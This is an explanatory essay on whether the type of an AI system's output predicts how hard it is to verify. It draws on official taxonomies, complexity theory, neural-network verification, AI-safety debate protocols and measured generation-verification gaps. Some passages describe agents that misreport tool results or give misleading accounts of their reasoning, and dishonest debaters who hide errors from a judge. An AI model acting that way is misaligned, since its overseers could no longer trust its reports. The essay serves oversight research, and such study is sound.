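# Does output type predict how hard an AI system is to verify?

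## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems report measurements, such as a quantity or an identity, some predict what will happen, some recommend a course of action, and some generate content such as text, pictures or code. A common claim is that people can check measurements and predictions fairly easily, that recommendations and generated content are harder to check, and that systems that recommend or generate therefore need closer oversight. The claim rests on two inferences, from the type of output to the difficulty of checking it, and from that difficulty to the amount of oversight needed. Either inference could fail while the other holds.

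An AI system's output type is the kind of thing it produces, and a single cancer ward might use systems of all four types. A measuring system reports something already true of its input, such as the volume of a tumour in a scan. A predicting system estimates something not yet known, usually a future event. The ward might use one to estimate a patient's chance of serious deterioration within the next day from their pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values. A recommending system ranks or proposes options, such as treatments, for someone to act on. A generating system produces new content, such as a discharge summary telling the family doctor what happened. In other settings, that content might be code, images or proofs.

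### Where the four types come from

Official lists are similar to this one but not identical. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many governments use. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act uses the same four words. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each of them. A prediction is "an estimate about an unknown value" derived from known ones. Content is new material, such as text or video. A recommendation suggests an action, product or service, or proposes a decision for a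 human to evaluate, such as a candidate to hire. A decision takes effect without human intervention.

The list omits measurement because the Commission defines prediction broadly enough to include it. The software estimates an unknown value, the tumour's volume, from known pixels. But measurements and forecasts should be distinguished when asking how hard an output is to check, because someone could find out the tumour's volume now but would have to wait to see whether a forecast of tomorrow's deterioration was right.

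The European Commission counts the treatment program's proposals as decisions once a hospital lets them take effect automatically. The proposals are still the same, and checking whether they are right takes the same work. "Decision" describes what happens to an output after it is produced, so it fits better under oversight than as a fifth output type.

The OECD (2022) gives a finer list in its framework for classifying AI systems. The "Task & Output" dimension has seven tasks: recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation, and reasoning with knowledge structures. Content generation appears separately, as a composite of forecasting and recognition. The framework also has a criterion for evaluation methods, with three possible answers: industry standards exist for this task and context, other methods exist, or no methods exist. The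 OECD probably wouldn't have included this criterion if it thought a system's task determined how well people can evaluate it.

In *AI Use Taxonomy*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024) list sixteen "activities". These include recommendation, content creation, detection, image analysis and prediction, which they limit to future outcomes. They come closer to the claim than any of the other official sources, because they expect each activity to have "unique implications for measurement and evaluation". But they leave those implications to future research, and an activity could have unique implications without being harder to verify.

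The hospital's four systems fall under these headings as follows, going by the published definitions.

| Hospital system | Output type | EU and OECD definition | OECD classification framework | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour volume | Measurement | Prediction | Recognition | Image analysis |
| Risk of deterioration | Prediction | Prediction | Forecasting | Prediction |
| Proposed treatment | Recommendation | Recommendation | Reasoning with knowledge structures, or goal-driven optimisation | Recommendation |
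| Discharge summary | Generated content | Content | Content generation (composite) | Content synthesis |

Real systems fit these categories less neatly. The OECD describes a credit-scoring system as making recommendations, although most people would call a credit score a prediction, because it estimates whether someone will repay. The European Commission acknowledges that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, but says it has its own category because it is so common in generative AI. Theofanos and colleagues treat combinations of types as normal, since decision making often contains a prediction and a digital assistant may both personalise and recommend. The OECD tested its framework in a survey in which 151 people each classified one of seven example systems. Their answers about the task were highly consistent for the credit scorer but only moderately consistent for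 a voice assistant and a shopping recommender.

The borders between output types are blurred enough that a bank can call its credit score a prediction or a recommendation. The score is the same either way, and so is the wait to see whether the borrower repays. If relabeling a system can move it from the easy group to the hard one without changing the check, the label cannot be what makes the check hard.

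### What checking involves

Like the list of types, the terms for checking AI systems are not settled. In August 2026, NIST announced a draft guide to assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comment on the meanings of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, among other things. For this claim, verification is best understood broadly, as finding out whether an output, or a system's output in general, is correct or good enough for its use.

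That definition covers both output checks, which verify a single output, and system checks, which verify how a system performs over the whole range of inputs it will meet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between two layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, someone monitors single outputs and can halt or override them, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. In systemic oversight, someone monitors aggregate behaviour, as when a designer looks for a decline in performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. In the paper's worked example, a tool looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits its diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer monitors it for drift.

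An output type can be easy to verify on one check and hard on the other. Suppose the deterioration program gives a patient a 20% risk. That estimate is compatible with either outcome, so the output check yields almost no evidence even after the outcome is known. But among a thousand patients with the same score, about two hundred should deteriorate, and the hospital can count them, although staff will treat the patients the program flags, which somewhat distorts the count. The discharge summary is nearly the reverse. A doctor who knows the patient can check one summary against the record in a few minutes, but to learn how the program performs across every kind of patient, the hospital needs many such readings and some agreement among the readers on what a good summary is. Anyone who claims that one output type is harder to verify than another therefore has to say which check they mean.

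Verification difficulty has three parts: the resources that the best available check needs, the delay before it gives a result, and the error that remains after it. Resources include expert time, equipment and computation. The delay can be seconds for a program that a computer tests automatically, or years for a forecast of whether a cancer returns. Error remains when the checker overlooks a mistake or when the reference answer, which scorers treat as correct, is wrong. These parts can vary separately. Scoring a deterioration forecast takes few resources, but the hospital has to wait for the outcome. A second specialist can give an opinion on a treatment quickly, but this takes a good deal of expert time and may repeat the same mistake. Because difficulty depends on the best available check, a new instrument or a better test can lower it without any change to the system.

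### The claim at its strongest

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make one of the most forceful cases for the claim, describing three stages in which oversight becomes harder. With conventional systems, an overseer checked a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, mainly for correctness. Systems that generate text or code made this much harder. Their outputs are open-ended and "often have no single correct answer to check against", users have to catch fabricated statements that read like facts, and the systems have unreliable abilities that nobody programmed. Agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, add a stream of intermediate actions that arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it. An agent may also call a tool wrongly, misreport what the tool returned, or give a misleading account of its own reasoning,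 and such errors then spread through the later steps of a plan.

On their account, reviewing outputs does not reliably catch an agent's errors, because they occur at rates and in patterns that review misses. Testing before release cannot cover every case either, they argue, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody listed in advance, and thorough tests of multi-step behaviour take far more resources than tests of single replies.

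Work on evaluation supports the middle stage, which concerns generated content. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) explains that scoring a translation or a summary usually means comparing it with one or a few reference answers. In open-ended tasks, a few references cannot cover all the acceptable outputs, so a good answer can score badly because it differs from them. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that need no reference. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) adds a difficulty with the system check. Public test sets leak into training data, so it is hard to find test problems that were not in a model's training data.

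This is a serious case, but it depends on open-endedness, which is only loosely tied to output type. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, separate well-defined outputs, such as the figures in a financial report, from ill-defined ones, such as a mind map, where a reader can hardly tell whether something is missing. They expect well-defined outputs to be easier to audit. Generative AI produces both. The leakage problem also shows that difficulty can come from something other than output type. Its example is a set of mathematical problems whose answers a grader can mark right or wrong, but the test is hard to trust because of where the training data came from.

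The contrast with older systems is also weaker than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues use a risk score as their example of the simple case, a single output whose correctness an overseer can try to ensure. But when a nurse has to act on a 20% risk, there is no correct answer to check it against, any more than there is for an essay. Mitchell and colleagues conflate having a single output with having something to check it against. Their paper is also a position paper about agents, which draws on earlier research and does not compare how hard different types of output are to check.

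Their sequence also has no stage for recommendations. The argument that recommendations are hard to verify is a separate one. A recommended treatment is right if it does better than the alternatives would have done, but the patient receives only one treatment, so no one can observe how the others would have turned out. This problem has nothing to do with open-endedness, so evidence that generated output is hard to verify doesn't support the same claim about recommendations.

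Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) order the types the other way round in *AI Snake Oil*. They are most skeptical of systems that predict what will happen to people, which they think often do not work at all.

### What would count as evidence

Two conditions have to hold for the claim to be true. Finding one generated essay that is hard to check and one measurement that is easy to check is not enough to show it, because every output type will include both hard and easy cases.

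The first is that difficulty differs more between output types than within them. Suppose that checking one output takes ten minutes on average for measuring systems and thirty for generating systems. If nearly all measuring systems lie between eight and twelve minutes, and nearly all generating systems between twenty-five and thirty-five, then the type of an unfamiliar system is an excellent guide to the work ahead. If the systems in both groups run from one minute to two hours, the averages can still be ten and thirty, and yet the type says very little about the next system through the door. Statisticians express this by splitting the total variance of difficulty D over output types T:

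Var(D) = Var(E[D | T]) + E[Var(D | T)]

The first term on the right is the spread of the type averages, and the second is the average spread within types. The condition is that the first term is larger. Cost, delay and remaining error have no common unit, so each needs its own comparison, made separately for output checks and system checks. If the claim held only for the cost of output checks, it would be much narrower than the one people usually make.

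The second condition is that the ordering holds when stakes and subject matter are fixed. Otherwise, the comparison mostly reflects where people happen to use each output type. Measuring systems tend to do one narrow job under controlled conditions, while people ask chatbots about everything, so a raw comparison would attribute to generation a difficulty that comes from its wide range of subjects. Stakes matter because of the words "good enough for their use". A loose check is enough for a film recommendation but not for a chemotherapy recommendation, so the same type of output takes more work to verify where an error does more harm.

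The cleanest evidence would come from asking the same question of systems with different output types. The hospital might ask whether a patient needs intensive care and get a risk score from one system, a recommendation to transfer from another, and a paragraph in the notes from a third. The patient and the consequences would be the same, so the claim would gain real support if the paragraph proved much harder to verify than the score. If all three were about equally hard to verify because each depends on the same unknown course of the illness, then the difficulty comes from the question, and the form of the answer adds little.

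### Why a true ordering would not settle oversight

Suppose that the ordering passed both tests. The claim's second step, to closer oversight, would still need an argument. Oversight intensity is how much testing, review, monitoring and authority to intervene an organisation or a regulator applies to a system. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and verification difficulty is only one of the things on which harm depends. In a simple model the harm to expect from one output is

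expected harm = e × m × h

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, m the chance that the check misses the error, and h the harm that a missed error does. Difficulty of verification acts mainly through m. With invented figures, let the tumour software be wrong once in a hundred scans, let the check miss one error in ten, and let a missed error do 1,000 units of harm, because doctors plan radiotherapy from the volume. The expected harm is 1 unit per scan. Let the program that drafts summaries be wrong once in ten, with a check that misses half the errors and a harm of 10 units each. That comes to 0.5. The system that is easier to verify leaves twice as much harm behind.

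The frameworks also consider factors other than output type. The European Commission tells providers to consider a system's level of autonomy, in the context of its intended purpose, when they devise human oversight, and the AI Act reserves its obligations for the systems that pose the most significant risks. Doshi and Moore treat the need for an audit as a separate dimension from how well-defined the output is. When someone asks a chatbot for further thoughts on a subject, the output is very hard to score, but nobody has to verify it.

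Difficulty of verification can be a reason against closer review, because adding reviewers who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones raises costs and catches few further errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills an overseer needs. If nobody can check a system's outputs well, it may be better to narrow what the system is allowed to do, or to keep it away from decisions where an undetected error would be serious.

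## What does complexity theory say about the cost of checking?

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size. It gives an exact meaning to the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In this theory, an answer is easy to check when it can come with a short proof, which depends much more on the question than on the output type.

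### Answers that come with a certificate

Someone without a clever method might have to try all 64 subsets of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 to find out whether any subset adds up to 9. Once somebody proposes 4 and 5, one addition confirms the answer. A list of a hundred numbers has about 10^30 subsets, but checking a proposed one still takes at most 99 additions.

The pair 4 and 5 is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes a "yes" quick to check. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have certificates. More exactly, a question belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure V such that

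the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short w for which V accepts (x, w)

Here x is the input and w is the certificate. The number of steps V takes and the length of w can each grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The definition puts no limit on how long it takes to find w. Most theorists believe that some questions in NP cannot be solved quickly, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

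If the question is whether some of the six numbers add up to 13, the answer is no, and a short argument shows why. The 34 is too big. If the 12 is included, the rest would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. If it is left out, the remaining four numbers total 14, so a subset totalling 13 would have to leave out exactly 1, which is also impossible. But for long lists of large numbers, nobody knows how to write a short argument for every "no", and most theorists expect that it can't be done.

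A program that answers these questions is a measuring system, because it reports something already true of the list. Its "yes" for 9 and its "no" for 13 have the same output type, but only a "yes" is guaranteed to have a short certificate. A program that writes out the subset {4, 5} is closer to a generating system. Its output is easier to check than a bare "yes", which leaves the reader to find the subset, so this case is a counterexample to the claim that generated outputs are harder to check.

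### Is checking easier in general?

NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people are therefore wrong to conclude from NP that verification is easier than generation in general. Their examples, such as solving equations and guessing passwords, show only that checking a solution is easier than finding one among problems where checking is easy.

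His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. If a program halts, running it will eventually show that, but if it is still running after a year, the checker still doesn't know whether it will ever stop.

The example works because Wentworth uses "generate" in a different sense from the one in NP. In the subset problem, the person finding an answer and the person checking it are given the same list. In the halting example, the generator may choose any program, including a trivial one, while the verifier must handle any program it is given. Multiplication is a less extreme example. It is easy to multiply two secret 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a fast way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly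 two prime factors. If the generator also provides the two primes, the check is easy.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, replied that most people's intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from ordinary work anyway. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thinks a customer can refuse work that is hard to check. Someone who asked for a program that halts, for example, can send back one whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a clearer one.

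Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who looks for outputs that seem clear but are not. The checker then needs a method that works for every input the adversary might choose. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Christiano accepted that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and other AI systems could do that.

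Christiano's and Wentworth's positions are logically compatible. "This code has a flaw" is a claim that something exists, and the flaw is its certificate. "This code has no flaws" is a claim about every possible input, so confirming individual flaws never establishes it. They disagree about which kind of claim matters when people delegate work to AI systems. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks delegation can work because he finds verification generally "easy". Christiano's position is more persuasive when a fair chance of catching an error is enough, but Wentworth's objection is hard to answer when one missed error would be a disaster.

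### Proving something about every input

A system check can require exactly this kind of claim about all inputs. Suppose a neural network labels a scan as showing a tumour, and the hospital wants a guarantee that the label won't change if the brightness of each pixel shifts slightly. For a scan x and a permitted shift δ, the network is locally robust if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ at each pixel i

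There are infinitely many such scans, so testing them one at a time can't prove the guarantee, though a single scan that changes the label would refute it.

The difficulty comes from the network's units, which in many networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a verifier knew which units were passing their numbers through, the network would be a linear formula, and standard methods would handle it quickly. But with n units there can be 2^n combinations to consider, which is about 10^90 for 300 units.

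Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network violate a simple property. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For the ReLU problem, the certificate is the offending input. A hospital, however, wants a guarantee that no such input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies that question as coNP-complete, even for networks only four units wide. "No such input exists" is the same kind of claim as "no subset adds up to 13", with a network in place of the list.

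A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the hardness comes from. He starts from a logical puzzle with m conditions, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, and turns it into a network with a single hidden layer. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the network's largest output is

max g(x) = (m − u) / 3

where u is the smallest number of conditions that any solution leaves unsatisfied. The output therefore reaches m/3 only if the whole puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always quickly find the largest output of such a network could also solve every puzzle of this kind, which is another NP-complete problem.

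*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's maximum output within any fixed factor. Guarantees that hold despite small errors in the network's own parameters, which analog hardware would need, are harder still. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) concludes that current complete verifiers, which always reach a definite answer given enough time, can't verify them. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, the alternative is an incomplete verifier, which runs in reasonable time but sometimes fails to reach an answer.

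Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, and advises the aircraft either to keep its course or to turn, so these are recommending systems. The method proved one property, about distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of total running time and timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table it was meant to replace. Proving robustness at one test point took 6 seconds for the smallest permitted shift and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a shift ten times as large, although the network and its output type were the same.

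None of these theorems depends on what the output means. The worst case is equally hard to verify whether the final number is the probability of a tumour, the score of a turn or the brightness of a pixel in a generated picture. A measuring system can therefore be intractable to verify in full.

The annual competition for verification tools covers several output types. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. Most of the large networks classify images, but one set of problems uses networks that generate pictures of a vehicle at a given distance. These have only five free inputs, compared with between 784 and about 150,000 for the image classifiers, so the generating system is not obviously harder to verify. However, the proof concerns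 a second network's assessment of the picture, which may differ from a person's. Proofs about the classifiers have a similar limitation, since a label can be proved stable and still be wrong.

The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance either. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it, a rule that works because violations have certificates.

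### A generated proof that a computer can check

An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

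Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the proof. It tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The proof is therefore a very large certificate. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One checker accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 parallel threads. Another took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads.

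People still have to read the statement, because the kernel can't know what the mathematicians meant to prove. The statement in this case is short. For every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it beforehand. The communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

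Statements can go wrong in small ways. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the post, understanding what the proof establishes requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the right statement is missing. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the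 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

The checker could be wrong too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, so he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that users still have to trust the consistency of set theory and the software that compiles and runs the checker. Several checkers written in different programming languages examined the Riemann proof, so a bug would have to appear in all of them to let an error through.

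### How a weak checker can question a stronger one

Most outputs don't come with a formal proof, but a checker who can ask questions can sometimes verify more than one who only reads. Suppose a powerful program outputs the claim that two networks of a thousand points have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The claim covers every relabelling, and nobody knows a short certificate that works in all such cases.

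In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check a program's claim that two networks have different structures by questioning the program. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program which network it started from. If the structures differ, a powerful program can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the program can only guess, so it has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds.

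Complexity theorists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes "no subset adds up to 13" for lists of any length. The question must be formal, and the checker must make random choices that the program can't predict. The program may need an enormous amount of computation to produce correct answers.

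In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei adapted this idea to human judges by proposing debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who wins. For example, if one system claims that a network is robust, the other can refute it by producing an input that changes the label, which the judge can run. In their idealised model, a fast judge who hears a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas one who reads a single argument is limited to NP. The model assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the final, small point right.

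Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the damaging input may exist but be infeasible to find. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into many plausible steps, one of which contains an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the argument fails somewhere but can't show the judge where.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to a smaller claim. A prover who doesn't know which step is false can't benefit from hiding it. Under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

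The main assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the steps' probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning are often unstable. If a conclusion needs a thousand independent steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. Mathematical proofs often have this form, but Lean can verify them because its kernel checks every step. A legal or medical argument of that length would be poorly suited to this kind of debate.

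### Where worst-case theory is a poor guide

These results concern the hardest inputs as problems grow, and a particular checker may never receive such inputs. Even the subset problem is easy when the numbers are small. If a hundred numbers are all below 1,000, every total is below 100,000, so a program can keep a table of the totals that subsets can produce. Whether the answer is "yes" or "no", the program finds it in about ten million steps, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second.

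Neural networks can also be easier to verify than the theorem suggests. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs into cases. Soltanalian proved, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, that adding a little random noise to the numbers in a network doesn't make every network easy to verify, so hardness doesn't always depend on their exact values. He doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard.

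A check that counts as fast in theory can still need a lot of computing power. The Xena post reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on its writer's computer quickly ran out of memory. The proof compiled only on a machine borrowed from Anthropic, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A theorem about computation does not determine what a trained model will be able to do. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does report that checking was easier than producing, as expected, for round trips that visit every point of a network once. The model ranked a correct trip above an incorrect one in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce a single correct trip. For most tasks people give to language models, no theorem predicts such a gap, so it has to be measured.

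Complexity theory also measures only computation, so it leaves out delays such as the wait for a forecast's outcome. The theory cannot yet classify the problem of checking whether a discharge summary is good, because someone would first have to define "good" precisely enough for a computer to test.

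## Do AI models check better than they produce, and on which tasks?

Language models judge some answers better than they produce them, but the advantage varies widely between tasks. In one set of experiments, a model nearly tripled its success at small Sudoku puzzles by discarding the answers it judged wrong, but gained almost nothing from doing the same with trivia questions. Both kinds of answer are generated text, so output type can't explain the difference.

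### How researchers measure the gap

The usual test has a model answer each question many times and then judge its own answers. If the answers it approves of are better on average than the full set, the model can recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

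Here f is the model that produces the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average quality of the answers. The same model can do both. Reweighting changes how much each answer counts, based on the checker's score. In the simplest case, it keeps the answers the checker accepts and discards the rest.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and, as a checker, accepts 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 18 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 72 accepted answers, 75% are right, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Dividing this by the 40 points left to gain gives a relative gap of 37.5%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results, so dividing the overall gap by the overall points left to gain gives a different figure when there are many questions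 of varying difficulty.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the gap depends on three numbers:

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a and b are equal, the gap is zero, because the checker can't tell right from wrong. The gap also shrinks as p approaches 100%. If the model in the example were right 90% of the time and judged answers just as before, 94.7% of its accepted answers would be right, a gap of less than 5 points. But more of its verdicts would be correct, 86.5% instead of 76%, simply because there would be more right answers to accept.

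A checker's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from experiments with 37 models. It uses a measure called verifier gain, the same calculation as in the worked example.

### One model, three tasks

Song and colleagues collected 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had the models judge each answer once. The table gives their results for two Qwen-2 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on factual questions (Natural Questions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles.

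| Task | 7B model: answers right | 7B model: gap | 72B model: answers right | 72B model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |
| School mathematics | 76.4% | 4.7 points | 81.7% | 2.4 points |
| Sudoku | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

One explanation for the factual questions is that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. A model that doesn't know who won an election can't tell whether its own answer is right. A finished Sudoku grid, by contrast, contains everything a checker needs. It is a certificate in the sense of complexity theory, and anyone can check it by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box.

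But most of the models couldn't take advantage of this. Checking its own answers made no difference to the 7B model's Sudoku results and made Llama 3 70B's slightly worse, although both models gained from checking their mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of marked mathematics in training but few examples of Sudoku checking. Even when a short check exists in theory, a particular checker may be unable to carry it out.

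The gap also depends on how researchers ask for the judgment. When Song and colleagues kept the answers that a 14-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability of being correct, the model lost 5.6 points on school mathematics. It gained 1.8 points when it wrote out its reasoning before judging each answer.

A negative gap means that a model's judgments make its answers worse, so checking isn't always easier than producing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2024) similarly proposes that models learn to imitate expert work directly, so their ability to produce it can exceed their understanding of it, whereas people usually need to understand such work before they can produce it.

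Training can also push the gap far in the other direction, leaving a model much better at checking than at producing. Razin and colleagues' model, which recognised round trips through a network but never produced one, had learned from pairs of correct and incorrect trips. They also proved that a model can learn to rank every right answer above every wrong one while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that factor is three and the model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance, it can become a perfect checker while its chance of producing a right answer is still at most three in a billion.

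Lu and colleagues found a similar split across nine sets of problems. Checking helped models most on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and small logic puzzles. It helped less on common sense, social science and natural science, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as producing it. Matrix multiplication needs no outside knowledge, but checking helped less there too, because the checker more or less has to redo the calculation.

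These results fit poorly with the claim that generated content is hard to check. Of these outputs, a factual answer is the closest to a measurement, since it reports something that is already true, and models gained least from checking there. A Sudoku grid is more like new content, and models gained most from checking it. The experiments show that the difficulty of checking varies a lot among generated outputs, but they don't compare measuring systems with generating ones, so they can't show how much it differs between output types.

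### Facts that a model half knows

The result for factual questions doesn't hold for every fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. After each pass through the training sentences, they tested the models on stating the facts and on judging whether a proposed answer was right.

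The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. This gap appeared only at intermediate amounts of training, since models with too little training could do neither and most models with enough training could do both. The gap could reappear when the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state the original facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

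Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two families of commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They couldn't control what these models had seen in training, so they chose facts from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of written coverage. Share prices get the most, basketball scores less, and winning lottery numbers very little. The models could state and recognise the recent, well-covered facts. With older or more obscure facts, they could often recognise a right answer they couldn't produce. With the most obscure facts, they could do neither.

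For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The higher percentages for checking don't establish that the model checks better than it produces, because a coin flip would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce the right score.

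The wrong scores also came from the researchers, not the model. GPT 5.4 would probably reject its own wrong scores less reliably, because it already treats a score it has just produced as plausible. If it rejected them just as reliably, the formula above would give it a gap of 37 points. The study by Davidson and colleagues is a better guide to what happens when a user asks whether something they have read is true, while Song and colleagues' method is closer to a model reviewing its own work.

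Davidson and colleagues also found that models they retrained on a new version of a fact stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. The commercial models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model that checks a discharge summary from memory might likewise approve a dose that is no longer recommended.

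### Why better models make errors that are harder to catch

A checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that these mistakes have different causes. They had 15 models produce and check answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

Checkers rejected more correct answers when the problems were harder. A checker often works out its own answer first and compares the two, so if its own answer is wrong, it rejects a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. But difficulty had no consistent effect on how often checkers accepted wrong answers.

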